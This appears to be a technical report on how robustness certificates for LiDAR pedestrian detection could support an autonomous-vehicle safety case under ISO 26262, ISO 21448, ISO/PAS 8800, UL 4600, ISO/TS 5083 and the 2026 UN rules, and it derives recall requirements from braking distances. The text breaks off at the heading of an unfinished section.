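# What an autonomous-vehicle safety case would require from certified 3D perception

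## Safety cases, 3D detectors and robustness certificates

An autonomous vehicle drives itself within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions its makers built it for. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe within its ODD. Regulators have begun to demand one. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes draft UN rules that require manufacturers to submit a safety case. A UN forum adopted the global rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

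Much of the argument depends on perception, the software that works out from sensor data what is around the vehicle. Modern perception relies on neural networks, which can give wrong answers when an input is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Yan and Yin (2025) review a decade of research on this well-known weakness in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. A robustness certificate addresses the weakness with a mathematical proof that, for one particular input, no change within a stated set can violate a given property of the output.

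### One pedestrian, from laser pulse to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 50 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (de Groot, Bertipaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a research car, built from a Toyota Prius, that shows what has to happen next.

LiDAR units on the roof send out laser pulses and time the echoes. Each echo becomes a point in space, and one full sweep gives a cloud of points. A frame is one such cloud together with the detector's output for it, and ten frames a second is typical. In the driving dataset from *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), an average frame holds about 177,000 points, but very few of them land on a distant person. In *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), another driving dataset,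 a labelled object 3 m away has up to 12,000 LiDAR points on it, while one 80 m away has no more than about 100.

The detector, a neural network called CenterPoint, finds objects in the sweep and gives each one a class such as "pedestrian", a confidence score, and a 3D box with a centre, three dimensions and a heading. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) describes this output for the same network. A tracker then links boxes from frame to frame, smooths them and estimates each object's velocity. The Delft car projects every track 4 seconds ahead. Its planner recomputes the route ten times a second, looking 7 seconds ahead and keeping the probability of collision with each obstacle under a fixed limit. A controller turns the chosen path into steering and braking.

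If a pedestrian is missing from the planner's list of obstacles, the car does not slow down for them. A missed detection does not always lead to this. The tracker can keep following a person through a gap of a frame or so. The Delft car also runs a simpler program that groups any points sticking up from the ground, so a person CenterPoint misses may still reach the planner as an "unknown object".

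At 10 m/s the car takes five seconds to cover the 50 m, which gives the detector about fifty chances to detect the same person. The whole continuous approach counts as one encounter.

### Scoring the detector

To score a detector, people first draw boxes around the real objects in a set of recorded frames. These labels are the ground truth. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and a reported box that matches none is a false positive.

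All of these figures move with the confidence threshold, the score below which the software throws a box away. Take 200 labelled pedestrians between 30 and 40 m from the car, and some invented counts:

| Confidence threshold | Boxes reported | Boxes that match a pedestrian | Recall | False positives | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 150 | 148 | 74% | 2 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 190 | 180 | 90% | 10 | 95% |
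| 0.3 | 230 | 190 | 95% | 40 | 83% |

At a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also produces more false detections, which may make the car brake hard in traffic. A recall figure therefore means little without its threshold.

It also means little without the matching rule. The usual rule is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose two identical boxes are 0.9 m long, 0.86 m wide and 1.71 m tall, roughly the size of a person. If one is shifted 30 cm along its length, they share 0.6 m of length and together span 1.2 m. Width and height cancel, so the IoU is 0.5. If the shift is 90 cm, the IoU is zero. Sun and colleagues count a pedestrian as found only if the IoU is at least 0.5, so their test allows about 30 cm of error in this example.

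Caesar and colleagues match by the distance between box centres on the ground instead, partly because a small position error can reduce a pedestrian's IoU to zero. They average the score over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The box that is 90 cm out is a miss under the IoU rule but a hit under all but the 0.5 m limit. The 4 m limit can accept a box on the pavement for a person standing in the road. The nuScenes scoring also leaves out labelled objects that returned no LiDAR or radar signal, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes. This is reasonable for comparing detectors but misleading in a safety case, because a pedestrian whom neither LiDAR nor radar registered does not lower the recall.

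### Claims, argument and evidence

In their safety-case templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a safety case as made up of claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are assertions about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is factual material, such as a test report. Arguments are the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. A claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to settle by testing, so engineers break it into narrower claims until each can be checked directly against evidence.

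Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a widely used way to draw the result. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, maintains the definition in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A fragment about pedestrians might contain these elements:

| Element | Shape | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | Perception errors do not put pedestrians at unacceptable risk |
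| Strategy (the reasoning step) | Parallelogram | Argue separately for each distance band |
| Solution (a pointer to evidence) | Circle | Recall test report, 30 to 40 m |
| Context | Rounded box | City streets, daylight, up to 36 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The test frames are representative of the ODD |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from a goal down to whatever supports it. Lines with hollow arrowheads attach context and assumptions.

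SCSC states that using GSN does not make an argument true, and Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that the notation offers little help in judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Assumptions, shown as an oval in the table, deserve particular suspicion. GSN defines an assumption as a statement that the author has chosen not to substantiate, so it could easily be the weakest part of the case.

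Bloomfield and colleagues use two devices to expose such weaknesses. A side claim justifies the step from the evidence to the claim above it. A defeater is a reason for doubt, and it can be either rebutting or undercutting. For the recall report, a road log full of missed pedestrians would be a rebutting defeater because it suggests that the claim is false. Discovering that engineers had recorded every test frame on one quiet street would be an undercutting defeater because the report would no longer give much reason to believe the claim, though the claim might still be true.

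### What a certificate proves

Write f for the detector, x for the input in one frame, S(x) for the perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of x that the certificate covers, and P for a property of the output. A certificate is a proof that

*for every x′ in S(x), the output f(x′) has property P.*

The guarantee depends on the choice of S and P. The textbook choice for S(x) is a ball containing every input within distance ε of x. If the distance is Euclidean over all coordinates at once, an ε of 10 cm allows one LiDAR point to move 10 cm, or a hundred points to move 1 cm each. Other sets describe physical changes. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses sets in which the car in front turns through a range of angles or sits at a range of distances. It certifies two properties on frames that contain such a car: that the system always reports the car with a confidence at or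 above a threshold, usually 0.8, and that the reported box always keeps some minimum IoU with the true one.

The proof covers only x and its neighbours. Even the next sweep normally falls outside a ball of this size. The car has moved a metre by then, so fifty points on a standing pedestrian have each shifted by about a metre relative to the sensor. Together, these shifts amount to a Euclidean distance of about 7 m, while the ball's radius is 10 cm.

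### Two ways to obtain one

Engineers can bound the network's outputs directly by replacing each input number with an interval containing every value S(x) permits, then propagating the intervals through the network layer by layer. If one unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, its result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The final layer produces an interval for the pedestrian's confidence score. If the lower end of that interval is above the threshold, no permitted change can make the detection disappear.

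Interval bounds can be wider than the true range because interval arithmetic does not account for two quantities depending on the same input. For example, a − a is always zero, but if a lies in an interval of width 0.2, interval arithmetic places the difference anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers, this slack can grow until the final interval is too wide to prove anything. Better methods, which Huang and colleagues list among the main families of certified defence, bound each layer with linear functions that preserve some of the dependence. They also split S(x) into pieces and bound each piece separately. These methods take more computing and get harder to apply as networks grow. A failed attempt means only that the method could not rule out a harmful change, not that one exists.

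Randomized smoothing treats the network as a sealed box. For a classifier, which gives one label per input, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each.
2. Run the original network on every copy and count the answers.
3. Output the most common answer. The network plus this vote is a new system, the smoothed classifier.
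4. From the count, work out a cautious lower limit p on the share of all possible noisy copies that would give that answer.
5. If p is above one half, certify the answer for every change of Euclidean size less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Otherwise abstain.

A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so a large majority for one answer cannot disappear. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the exact distance over which the majority must survive. With σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 votes for one answer, p is about 0.989 and the certified radius is about 0.57 in the input's units.

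A detector outputs numbers as well as labels, and voting does not work well for numbers. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore takes the median of each box coordinate over the noisy copies. In its experiments on camera images, with σ = 0.25 and changes up to 0.36, its theorem guarantees that the median for any changed image stays between roughly the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the noisy outputs on the original. The same reasoning works for a confidence score. If the detector would score the pedestrian above 0.5 on at least 92.5% of all possible noisy copies, no change up to 0.36 can bring the median score below 0.5.

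A smoothing certificate holds only with a stated confidence, because nobody can run all possible noisy copies of an input. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) writes this confidence as 1 − α, where α is an error rate that the engineers choose in advance. The customary settings for classifiers, 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, leave a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023). That chance is small for one input, but over 10,000 inputs it allows for about ten false certificates.

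The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed detector. If the car runs the original network once per sweep, the certificate does not cover it. To run the smoothed detector, the car would have to process every noisy copy of every sweep. With the 2,000 copies that Chiang and colleagues used, at ten sweeps a second, that is 20,000 detector runs a second. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. Their original detector had an average precision (a score that combines precision and recall across thresholds) of 48.66%. Smoothing cut it to about 32%, and the certified average precision was about 4%. An actual attack lowered the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%, which they took as a sign that the certified bound is loose, though a stronger attack might have lowered it further.

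### Stable is not the same as right

The smoothing theorem proves that the network's prediction will not change for nearby inputs, whether or not that prediction is correct. Suppose that fog leaves only a few points on the pedestrian and the detector scores them at 0.05, too low to pass the threshold for a box. If nearly all the noisy copies agree, the method can certify just as rigorously that the detector will miss the pedestrian under every change in the set. A detector that consistently misses people in fog would therefore receive strong certificates for reporting an empty road.

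A certificate is evidence of correct detection only if P refers to the ground truth, which requires a label. Chiang and colleagues count a detection as certifiably correct when even the worst box that the bounds allow has an IoU with the true box above a set threshold. Certified recall is the number of certifiably correct detections divided by the number of labelled objects. If the detector finds 180 of the 200 pedestrians in the earlier example and 120 of those detections are certifiably correct, recall is 90% and certified recall is 60%.

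Engineers can compute certified recall before deployment on recorded frames, even if each frame takes hours. The result applies to the road only as far as those frames match what the car will encounter, and the two can differ in something as basic as the sensor. de Groot and colleagues trained their detector on nuScenes, whose LiDAR has 32 beams, but mounted 128-beam units on their car, so certified recall on nuScenes frames would not establish how well the detector performs on that car.

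A car on the road has no ground-truth labels, so a certificate computed for a live frame can show that the detector's output is stable, but not that it is correct. A failure to certify could serve as a warning that a small change in the input might change the output. But when the detector reports an empty road, a successful certificate does not rule out that it has missed someone. The car also has to finish the computation in about a tenth of a second, before the next sweep arrives.

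The pedestrian at 50 m will appear in about fifty frames, and a safety case has to show that the car will stop for that pedestrian and every other one in the ODD. It therefore has to explain how a statement about one frame supports a claim about the vehicle.

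## Which standards apply and what each asks of perception evidence

Road-vehicle engineers already have standards for using evidence about a part's behaviour to argue that a vehicle is safe. ISO 26262 deals with parts that malfunction. Later standards deal with software that runs as designed but still describes the scene incorrectly, which is usually how a detector misses a pedestrian.

### ISO 26262: parts that malfunction

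ISO 26262, currently in its 2018 edition, covers functional safety, which means controlling the risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction can come from a random hardware failure, such as a worn-out memory chip, or from a systematic fault, such as a coding error present in every copy of the software.

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list the ways a function could go wrong in particular driving situations and rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three scales in full. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability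 runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A lookup table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D. Events below A are labelled QM ("quality management"), meaning ordinary quality control is enough.

When severity, exposure and controllability are all rated 1 or higher, the table sets the ASIL by their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. If a fault blinds the LiDAR of a driverless car on a city street, the car could kill someone (S3), it meets pedestrians on most trips (E4), and nobody is at the wheel to step in (C3). The total is 10, so the event is ASIL D. An attentive driver might lower controllability to C2 and the event to ASIL C.

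The ASIL determines how strict the development work has to be. For systematic faults, ISO 26262 prescribes methods of design, review and testing, with more of them at higher ASILs, but sets no target failure rate. For random hardware failures, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour (one in 100 million hours) for an ASIL D hazard and fewer than 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C.

The ASIL D figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour is the wrong target for a detector's per-frame miss rate, because many single-frame misses harm no one. The tracker may fill in the missing detection, or the pedestrian may stay on the pavement. The target would also be impossible to check. At ten frames a second there are 36,000 frames in an hour, so it works out at about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per frame, and nobody could label enough frames to verify that. The invented detector in the previous section missed 10% of pedestrians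 at its middle threshold, which is some eleven orders of magnitude worse.

A more serious problem is that the hardware target assumes failures happen at random, and a detector's misses do not. Identical chips wear out at different, unpredictable times, so engineers can measure an average rate over many chips and apply it to the next one. A detector that misses a person in fog will miss the same person every time it is given the same sweep, and so will every other car running the same software. Its failures are concentrated in particular conditions, so the rate per hour depends mostly on how much fog there is. For the same reason, duplicating the network does not reduce its misses. Two independent computers that each fail once in 10,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, but two copies of one network given the same sweep will miss the same people.

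A certificate is of limited use under ISO 26262. The perturbation set describes changes to the input, whatever their cause, so it can cover some sensor faults. If an ageing LiDAR unit misreads every distance by up to 2 cm and the set contains all such errors, a certificate tied to the true box shows that the fault would not have hidden the pedestrian in that frame. The certificate does not cover a fault in the computer that runs the network, because that fault changes the detector itself and the proof applies only to the detector as designed. ISO 26262 also requires engineers to justify their confidence in any software tool whose errors could let a fault go undetected. This applies to the program that computes the certificates, since careless rounding could lead it to issue false ones.

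### When a QM rating misleads

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm use a worked example to argue that perception software with a QM rating can still cause harm, although some engineers take the rating to mean that it cannot.

The car in their example is level 2, so it steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. A feature lets the driver take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. The team rated this event S2, E2 and C2, which totals 6 and makes it QM. They also noted that the driver is responsible for activating the feature safely.

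No part malfunctioned in this example, so the relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It leads to a different result from the same ratings. As Abbaspour and colleagues apply it, an event with severity and controllability both above zero needs an assessment of the remaining risk, even if exposure is low. A component can therefore be QM under ISO 26262 and still need safety work under ISO 21448.

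The case shows that a hazard can pass through the QM filter, but not how often this happens. In the example, the remaining risk is assumed to be above the acceptable level. The QM rating depends heavily on the exposure estimate. If the team had rated such roads E4, the same table would have given ASIL B.

A driverless car has no supervising driver whose ability to intervene could lower a hazard's rating, so its perception hazards will seldom be rated QM at first. However, ISO 26262 allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, and one permitted split assigns ASIL D to the first element and QM to the second. A neural detector might then be the QM element, with a simpler obstacle check as the ASIL D element. Reviewers should ask whether the simpler check detects the people the neural detector misses.

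### ISO 21448: a detector that works as built

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It has two central terms. A functional insufficiency is a design limit that can cause a hazard even when the system works as built, such as a detector's tendency to miss people in fog. A triggering condition is whatever in the scene turns that limit into hazardous behaviour, in this case the fog. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by people.

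The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in clear daylight and the car stops | Area 2: fog thins the LiDAR returns and the detector misses the pedestrian |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd scene nobody has considered, which the car handles well | Area 3: an odd scene nobody has considered, in which the car hits someone |

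Engineers shrink area 2, the known hazards, by improving the design or narrowing the ODD, for instance by keeping the car off the road in fog. They shrink area 3, the unknown hazards, by searching for them through driving, simulation and analysis until they can argue that few enough remain.

How few is enough depends on an acceptance criterion, which the manufacturer has to choose and defend. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that can justify the choice. The new system should be at least as good overall as what it replaces. Its benefits should outweigh the risks it adds. Its makers should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Its contribution to deaths should be negligible compared with the lowest natural death rate in the population. These principles can conflict. A car that is slightly safer than human drivers might meet the first but fail the third, if a cheap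 extra sensor would have made it much safer.

Engineers then break the criterion down into validation targets for classes of scenario. The same paper gives the example of a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. To support that with 95% confidence by driving alone, a test fleet would need to cover about three million kilometres without an event, because a car that only just met the limit would have roughly a 5% chance of doing so.

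Certificates are most useful in area 2, for triggering conditions that can be written as a perturbation set, such as vibration of the sensor mount. Engineers measure how far vibration displaces the points, define a set that contains every displacement up to that size, and compute certified recall on labelled frames. If the set contains the effect of vibration, the result is stronger than any number of test drives with vibration, because it covers the worst case as well as the cases that happened to occur. The assumption that the set contains this effect is a side claim, in the terms of the previous section, and needs its own evidence. A measurement showing larger displacements on cobbled streets would undercut it.

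Many known conditions are harder to put in this form. Fog removes some LiDAR points and adds false ones where droplets reflect the pulse, so a set that only allows points to move by a few centimetres does not include its effects. A pedestrian carrying a sheet of plywood is easy to describe in words, but a formula covering all the point clouds they might produce is much harder to write.

A proof can't cover most unknown conditions, because somebody has to define the set of inputs before the proof can start. However, it covers every input in the set regardless of cause, so it would also hold for a cause nobody had thought of, such as a new kind of dirt on the sensor window, if the effect stayed inside the set. That gives some protection against small surprises, but those in area 3 tend to be large, such as a person lying in the road or dressed as a traffic cone.

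When a proof fails, engineers can still search the set for an input that defeats the detector. If they find that the detector misses a pedestrian turned 40 degrees from facing the camera, they have a new triggering condition and can move it from area 3 to area 2. The acceptance criterion also requires the probability of meeting that condition on the road, which neither the proof attempt nor the search provides.

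### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for the network itself

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to a vehicle function whether or not it contains a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adds guidance for the parts that do. It was published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. The first edition is still current, but ISO's catalogue lists it as "to be revised", so a safety case should record which edition it follows.

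The document covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies (such as a missed pedestrian), systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that themselves use AI.

Its contents list shows where a certificate could fit. According to ISO, clause 9 covers the derivation of AI safety requirements, with sub-clauses on refining the input space definition, restricting output insufficiencies, and designing metrics and thresholds. Clause 12 covers verification and validation, clause 13 safety analysis, and clause 14 measures during operation. Clause 8 covers the assurance argument that connects the evidence, including the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

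Abbaspour and colleagues show what applying clause 9 might produce. They start with a requirement that the car use diverse sensing to check that it is inside its ODD, then derive narrower requirements for the software that does the checking. The robustness requirement allows accuracy to fall by less than 1% under GPS errors of up to 5 m, blurred or noisy camera frames, and light to moderate rain or fog.

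An engineer could turn the first part of that into a perturbation set, since "every position within 5 m of the true one" is already a mathematical description. But before anyone can certify against "light to moderate rain", someone has to model mathematically what rain does to the sensor data and show that the model is faithful.

Certified recall can directly address the other half of the requirement, the permitted loss of accuracy. In the earlier example, the detector found 90% of 200 pedestrians, and certified recall was 60%. On those frames, no change within the set can push recall below 60%. To prove a loss of less than one percentage point, certified recall would have to be above 89%. The true worst case may lie anywhere between 60% and 90%, so the certificate cannot show whether the detector meets the requirement.

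The meaning of the paper's reliability requirement depends on what counts as a classification. At least 99% of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. The paper also requires the software to produce a score at least five times a second, which is at least 180,000 scores in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in 180,000 scores, while the second limit allows one. The two limits make sense together only if they count different things, for example single scores in one and whole episodes in the other. Anyone setting a recall requirement for a pedestrian detector also has to choose whether to count frames or encounters.

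The input space definition describes everything the network is supposed to handle, such as daylight city streets with pedestrians at up to 50 m, seen by one model of LiDAR. Even 10,000 certified frames leave nearly all of that space uncovered, so extending the result to the rest still requires a statistical argument. That argument depends on how the engineers collected the data, which clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers at length.

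The assurance argument should include the certificate's limits along with its result. A reader needs to know the sensor, the confidence threshold, the matching rule, the perturbation set, which frames the engineers left out, and whether the proof concerns a smoothed detector that the car does not run. A certificate also applies to only one set of network weights, so engineers have to recompute every certificate after retraining. This matters in operation because Clause 14 includes retraining and renewed approval, and Abbaspour and colleagues describe re-approval of a modified AI system as mandatory before release.

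### UL 4600: the argument as a whole

UL 4600 covers the safety case rather than the component, and was written for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current third edition is dated 17 March 2023 (UL, 2023). It extended the framework to autonomous trucks, added requirements on behaviour after an incident and made the definition of one preferred kind of safety performance indicator more precise.

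UL 4600 is claim-based. It prescribes the topics a safety case must address and leaves the manufacturer to make and support the claims. The topics include sensing, machine learning, data integrity, testing and tool qualification. The standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety, no required number of test miles and, according to UL's outline, no acceptable risk levels.

Under each topic, the standard lists prompt elements that the safety case team should consider. The scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a team cannot assume it has finished once it has worked through every prompt. Prompts help teams remember known hazardous scenarios (area 2 in ISO 21448) but are of limited help in finding unknown ones (area 3).

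For perception, the safety case has to argue credibly that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects within its ODD, whatever sensors it carries. Certified recall can be one of several pieces of evidence for that claim. It is most useful for showing whether the detector only narrowly found the people it found, which is where an ordinary test report is weakest. On its own it would make a weak case, because "relevant objects" includes objects that are not labeled in the test data.

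A safety performance indicator (SPI) tests a claim in the safety case against what happens after launch. It consists of a measurement and a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence against the claim. Suppose the safety case assumes that the test frames resemble frames recorded on the road, and engineers could certify the detector's output on 70% of the test frames. They could run the same computation overnight on frames logged by the fleet, without labelling them. If the share fell to 50%, the assumption would be in doubt. This SPI detects a change in the data or in the detector's stability but not in its correctness, so the safety case would need another indicator for missed pedestrians, based on labelled samples or disagreements between sensors.

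### ISO/TS 5083: the frame for automated driving

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification (TS), is the newest of the group. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) lists the British publication, which is identical to the ISO text, as current and dated 31 May 2025. BSI gives its scope as level 3 systems, in which a human must take over on request, and level 4 systems, which need no human within their ODD. The scope runs from design through verification and validation to activities after deployment, and excludes systems that were already in operation or under development when the document was published.

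Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient by themselves at automation level 3 and above. They describe two newer documents as complementary, with UL 4600 supplying the structure of claims and evidence and ISO/TS 5083 supplying system-level principles, risk criteria and validation metrics. They say ISO/TS 5083 treats a safety case as proof of acceptable safety for specific features in specific environments.

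That last condition affects where a certificate can be reused. The same detector may serve a motorway feature and a city feature in one car, but pedestrian recall certified on motorway frames, which contain hardly any pedestrians, would be of little use in the city feature's safety case.

### The UN regulations of 2026

Standards are mostly voluntary, but regulation decides whether a car may be sold. The UN's vehicle-standards forum, WP.29, changed the regulations in a vote that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* dates to 24 June 2026. The forum adopted matching rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 state parties. A vehicle produced in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.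 Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China.

Neither the UN Regulation nor the GTR took effect at once. UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections to the UN Regulation. Unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object, the regulation will become law at the end of January 2027 for the parties that did not object. For the GTR, each country is expected to start a process for bringing all or part of it into national law, but may conclude that it cannot, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

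Both sets of rules require the safety case to be reviewed. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the reviewer is a type-approval authority under the UN Regulation and, where the country's system calls for one, a designated assessor under the GTR. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service.

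The rules contain no single performance figure that is enough to show compliance. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes this point about the draft GTR. Japan's representative told WP.29 that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). NHTSA's outline of the GTR lists six groups of provisions, and none of them is a minimum recall or detection range. The benchmark applies to the whole vehicle, which has to drive at least as well as a competent human. A manufacturer therefore has to work out what recall its detector needs and persuade an authority that the figure is right.

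The rules specify the outcome that sensing must support, which is that the vehicle avoids collisions with safety-relevant objects. Draft guidance gives an illustrative list of such objects, and one proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add animals and children, including those under the vehicle. A roof-mounted LiDAR returns no points from a child under the car, so perturbations of the point cloud are irrelevant to that hazard, and a safety case built around certified LiDAR recall would miss it. The choice of objects also determines which ones count towards recall. When experts considered a separate proposal to include animals among road users, some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

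Manufacturers have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles already contain criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains. These requirements matter for certificates because simulation is a convenient source of perfectly labelled frames. If engineers certify a detector on simulated sweeps, the proof is exact for those sweeps, but its value for the road depends on whether the simulated LiDAR behaves like the real one. A simulator can be good enough to test braking and still produce too many LiDAR points on pedestrians.

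Under the draft guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), assessors may also choose confirmatory tests with the safety case's claims in mind, run them virtually, and test at or beyond the boundary of the ODD. Coverage is to be judged on the operating environment, the vehicle's driving competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, and none of these is enough alone. A percentage of certified frames doesn't fit neatly under any of the four, so engineers would have to report it by environment and scenario for it to count towards coverage, for example as certified recall for pedestrians crossing at dusk.

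These details may change. The guidance creates no obligations of its own, and the drafting group has already listed safety-case requirements among the provisions to improve. A successor group is due to discuss them in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to an agenda on GlobalAutoRegs. Another WP.29 group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027, also according to GlobalAutoRegs.

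### Where a certificate fits

The entries below assume a certificate tied to the ground truth.

| Standard or regulation | Question asked | What a certificate adds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Have engineers controlled the risk from malfunctions? | Evidence that a bounded sensor fault would not hide a labelled object in the tested frames | Faults in the computer or the code, total loss of a sensor, and misses without any malfunction |
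| ISO 21448 (2022) | Is the vehicle safe when everything works as built? | Worst-case evidence for known triggering conditions that fit a perturbation set | Conditions nobody can formulate or has thought of, and how often each one occurs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (first edition, 2024, to be revised) | Does the AI component meet requirements derived from vehicle safety? | A lower limit on recall under stated changes to the recorded frames | Whether the required recall is right, the rest of the input space, and any retrained version |
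| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Does the safety case address every relevant topic with credible arguments? | Support for a detection claim, and a possible safety performance indicator | Unlabelled objects, and the step from frames to the behaviour of the vehicle |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Is the automated driving system acceptably safe from design through service? | Component evidence for one feature in one environment | Tracking, planning, braking, fallback and monitoring |
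| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 (adopted 2026) | Can the manufacturer show an authority that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk? | Supporting evidence within the safety case | The comparison with a competent driver, the credibility of simulated frames, and coverage of the ODD |

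## Setting recall requirements for pedestrians by range

None of the standards or UN rules gives a recall figure, so the manufacturer has to derive one. The derivation naturally starts with braking, because detecting a pedestrian too late for the car to stop does little to protect them.

### How far ahead the car has to know

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the car's lane. To stop short of them, the car must have them on its list of obstacles by the distance

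*d = v·t + v²/(2a) + m*

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay between the planner learning of the pedestrian and the brakes taking hold, a is the deceleration, and m is the gap the car should leave. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to slow, and the second is its braking distance.

With a delay before braking of t = 0.5 s, a deceleration of a = 6 m/s² and a margin of m = 4 m, a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers 6.9 m before braking and 16.1 m while braking. Adding the margin gives d = 27 m. The same calculation gives 14 m at 30 km/h and 56 m at 80 km/h.

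Each of these inputs needs a justification. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3 s for an automated vehicle's total delay from sensor to actuator. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) uses 1.5 s, a figure for surprised human drivers. At 50 km/h, the 1.2 s difference adds nearly 17 m of travel.

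The deceleration matters just as much. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of pedestrian and cyclist safety, uses 7.72 m/s², from the test protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. Mori and colleagues put the minimum for an emergency stop at 7 m/s², even on wet roads. The 6 m/s² above is therefore slightly cautious for a car in good condition, but an ODD may include worn tyres and standing water. If those reduce *a* to 4 m/s², the distance at 50 km/h rises from 27 m to 35 m.

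The formula in Mori and colleagues would be needlessly strict as a detection requirement for a city car. It assumes that the car accelerates towards the obstacle at 10 m/s² throughout its reaction time. For a stationary object and a car at 50 km/h, the formula gives about 92 m. They designed it to decide which vehicles a motorway test should include, and including too many in such a test does little harm.

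### Confirming a detection

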